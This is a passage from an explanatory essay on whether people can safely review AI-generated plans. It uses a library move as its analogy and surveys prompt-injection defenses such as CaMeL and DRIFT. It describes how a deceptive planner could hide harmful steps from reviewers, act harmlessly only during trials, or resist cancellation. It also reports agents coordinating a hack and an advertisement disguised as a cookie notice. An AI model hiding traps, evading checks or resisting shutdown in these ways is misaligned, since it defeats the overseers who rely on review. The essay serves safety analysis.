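If the plan is a program that searches, she can read the procedure but not the choices it will make. For example, the plan might have the movers compare every possible order for the remaining rooms each morning and use the fastest. Twelve rooms can be moved in about 479 million different orders. She can approve all of them at once if they are harmless, but she can't give that kind of approval if the program is allowed to consider anything that would speed up the move. Testing it on a few made-up mornings would show her some of its choices,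 but not what it will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

With replanning, she has only the first day's instructions at the start. By day ten she will know how the first nine days went, which will help her judge the next instructions. But she will have to read each day's instructions while the movers wait, 20 times in all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

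### Traps and harms that nobody sees

A commenter on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a plan to build microscopic machines. The AI might instead provide a booby trap, a plan that looks like the one requested but does something else. The commenter thought that avoiding this requires an AI that is really trying to write the plan people asked for. People might be able to understand a plan they could never have invented, but the commenter didn't see how they could be confident of telling good plans from traps.

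Another commenter was more worried about an AI that does exactly what people ask when they ask for the wrong thing. The example was a design for a fusion power generator. The generator works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb.

These dangers call for different kinds of review. An honest source would answer the question about the bomb truthfully, so adding reviewers helps because they will think of more questions. A source that has set a trap can lie, and it can choose where to hide the harmful step. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and reviewers have time to examine 100 of them closely. If there is one accidental flaw, equally likely to be in any step, they have a 10% chance of examining the flawed step. If the source can predict which 100 steps they will examine, it can put the harmful step somewhere else. The reviewers can restore the 10% chance by choosing steps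 at random after they receive the plan.

Review may work because checking a plan can be much easier than inventing it. Suppose someone claims that White can force checkmate in three moves and writes down White's answer to each of Black's replies. With 30 legal moves in each position, a reviewer has at most 900 lines to check, while someone looking for the checkmate without help might have to examine 24 million. But this check only confirms that the plan achieves its goal. Confirming that a plan does no harm is more difficult, because outside a game like chess nobody can list every form that harm might take.

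Reviewers can also ask for a reason for each step. If the plan has the library give up its old building on day two, the director can ask why and remove the step if the answer is poor. A harmful step that does nothing for the move would be hard to justify. Asking for reasons is less effective when the harm comes from a combination of steps that are each reasonable separately. A plan with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and few reviewers would ask about every pair.

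Finally, people can try the plan on a small scale, for example by moving one room first. Trials are good for finding problems that appear quickly and often, but if something goes wrong only once in 1,000 uses, 100 trials have a 90% chance of missing it. Trials reveal more about fixed plans than about adaptive ones. A fixed list calls for the same actions whether or not it is a trial, although their effects may change with scale. A contingent plan could have a branch that starts once 10,000 books have arrived, which a trial with one room would never reach. A source that replans might work out that it is in a trial and give harmless advice until the trial ends.

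Review therefore works best for tasks with known rules, and for tasks where harm would show up early and people could undo it. Moving a library and checking a mathematical proof are mostly like this. Review is less reliable when the effects are delayed, irreversible or beyond the reviewers' understanding, as with the DNA sequence that people retype into an email. For such tasks, the fact that a plan looks fine to reviewers is weak evidence that it is safe, particularly if the search that found it favored plans that reviewers approve.

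Reviewing a finished plan may also be too late. The commenter who described the booby trap pointed out that an AI could do harm while still planning, for instance by taking over more computers to help it understand some chemistry.

### Canceling the move halfway

On the tenth evening, the director learns that the new building's roof leaks, and she cancels the move.

A fixed plan can't respond to being stopped. If the movers go home on day eleven, emptying the history section is still on that day's list, but nothing in the plan will send for other movers. The director is left with about 20,000 books in each building. She is in much more trouble if the plan had her end the lease on the old building on day two. The AI may have included that step to make canceling harder, or just to save rent. She could have caught it by asking, for each of the 20 days, whether the library could still return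 to the old building if everyone stopped that evening.

She also has time to intervene because the move takes 20 days. A computer could finish a list of commands before she noticed anything wrong.

A contingent plan can include a response to the director's cancellation, such as returning the books to their old shelves or, unhelpfully, carrying on until the library's board confirms her decision in writing. She can find either response by reading the plan in advance, but some branches could undo a cancellation by accident. "If no books move for a day, call the relief crew" is a sensible precaution against illness, but it would also restart a move that she had stopped.

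A program that searches can find a response its author never considered. If it only compares sequences for moving the rooms, it will produce a sequence for day 11 that the movers can ignore. If it considers any way to get the books into the new building by day 20, it may find that the deputy director can also authorize work, and tell the movers to call him. Nobody wrote that step, so the director couldn't have found it by reading the plan.

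She could add a rule that the movers must not run the program after she cancels. But a program that can predict a cancellation might act before it happens. For example, it could move the children's books first, because she wouldn't want to cancel and leave those packed away. A program that assumes people will obey, as the planning oracle does, wouldn't do this, but it also wouldn't prepare for a cancellation.

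With replanning, she can stop the advice by ending the calls, as long as the movers can't reach the source another way and it hasn't given instructions to anyone else. If the movers call to ask what to do about the cancellation, the source can tailor its answer to that situation. She may even want its help, because it might have the only complete record of which books are in which boxes. She would need the source less if she kept her own copy of the record.

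Having people carry the boxes makes it easier for the director to stop the move. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents adapted at run time, and there were no human executors who could have refused to take the next step.

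### Agents that settle their plans in advance

Engineers have built language-model agents that settle their plan before reading anything an outsider might have written. This is meant to prevent *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in an email or webpage. Tests of these agents therefore concern manipulation from outside and don't show what would happen if the planner itself were harmful. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume that the planner is trustworthy. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) say they don't try to defend against alignment failures in the model itself.

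Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call one such design *plan-then-execute*. In their example, someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant settles on two commands, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third command, but they can still change what the email says.

In a more flexible version, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the plan is a program. One language model writes the program from the user's request alone. Another model, which can't issue commands, extracts details such as email addresses from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks commands that would use that data in forbidden ways.

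Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and messaging. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of the 97 require an agent to change its plan along the way, and wrote 60 new tasks that all do. They also tested DRIFT, a system that starts with a plan but can revise it during execution. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The table shows how many tasks agents solved when they were not under attack.

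| Test | Restriction | Solved without it | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girrens and Wang, AgentDojo | Checks on how data may be used, added to an agent that already plans in advance | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 60 new tasks, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.3% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, 60 new tasks, GPT-4o | DRIFT | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Foerster and colleagues, 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve | Planning before seeing the screen | 100%, by selection | 28.4% in one attempt, 56.9% in at least one of five |

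CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks isn't typical of everyday work, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that no plan settled in advance could handle. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how much a person could have helped. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37.8% of the time without a defense, less than 1% of the time against DRIFT, and never against CaMeL. Allowing controlled changes to the plan therefore recovered more than half of the lost tasks with only a small loss of security.

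On AgentDojo, where few tasks need a new plan, the losses are smaller. Kolluri and colleagues report that defenses of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30%. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL solved 49 of the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, but there was no undefended agent for comparison.

The large drop that Girrens and Wang found comes mainly from treating observations as untrusted. Their checks stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but also rejected many legitimate plans because an important action depended on outside data. An agent can't pay an invoice, for example, without using the account number on it.

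Settling the plan early can save computation. Foerster and colleagues found that their agent, which settles the plan early, used 1.88 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) as an undefended agent. A version that consulted the planner at every step used 29.6 times as many as the undefended agent.

Checks on data can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make, which may help them stay alert. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' tests, an agent that needed approval for every important action required about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while an agent that tracked its data and asked only when an action broke a rule required about 19.

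### Checking plans automatically

A computer can do some of the director's reading for her. Nikolaou and colleagues' system turns a plan into a map of every path it could take, then checks the map against rules such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". Of 28 rules from CaMeL, it could check 22 from the plan alone. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

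The system also caught all seven unsafe plans in another test, but the researchers had written each plan to break one of their own rules. It treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans. It can check rules that require one action to remain possible after another. The director could use a rule like this to require that the library can always move back.

When a plan fails the check, the system tells the planner which path broke the rule and lets it try again. Girrens and Wang's system instead abandons the request, so that nobody can keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. They designed this precaution with outside attackers in mind, but it would matter even more with a harmful planner, which could otherwise use each rejection to learn what the checks miss.

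Abandoning the request is a poor response to ordinary mishaps, though. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that even a missing piece of software can break a fixed plan, so agents working in changing conditions often need to replan. They admit that replanning lets untrusted material influence the new plan. *Kaer* (2026) proposes that the planner receive only a narrow report of what went wrong, and that each repaired plan meet the same rules as the original unless the user authorizes an exception. In the library, the movers could report "van unavailable" without forwarding the garage's email, and the director could check the new instructions against her original rules.

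If a plan has branches, outsiders can partly influence what the agent does even when nobody can rewrite the plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the pop-up that asks visitors to accept tracking. The agent's plan had a branch for closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Every step was in the original plan, but the attacker controlled the observation that selected the branch.

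A harmful planner would be a different problem, because software that follows a plan exactly would also carry out any trap in it. Automatic rules could still help, since a ban on paying unknown accounts blocks the payment whether an attacker or the planner chose the account. They would do little in the fusion generator example, because the people writing the rules are the same people who didn't think to ask about the bomb.
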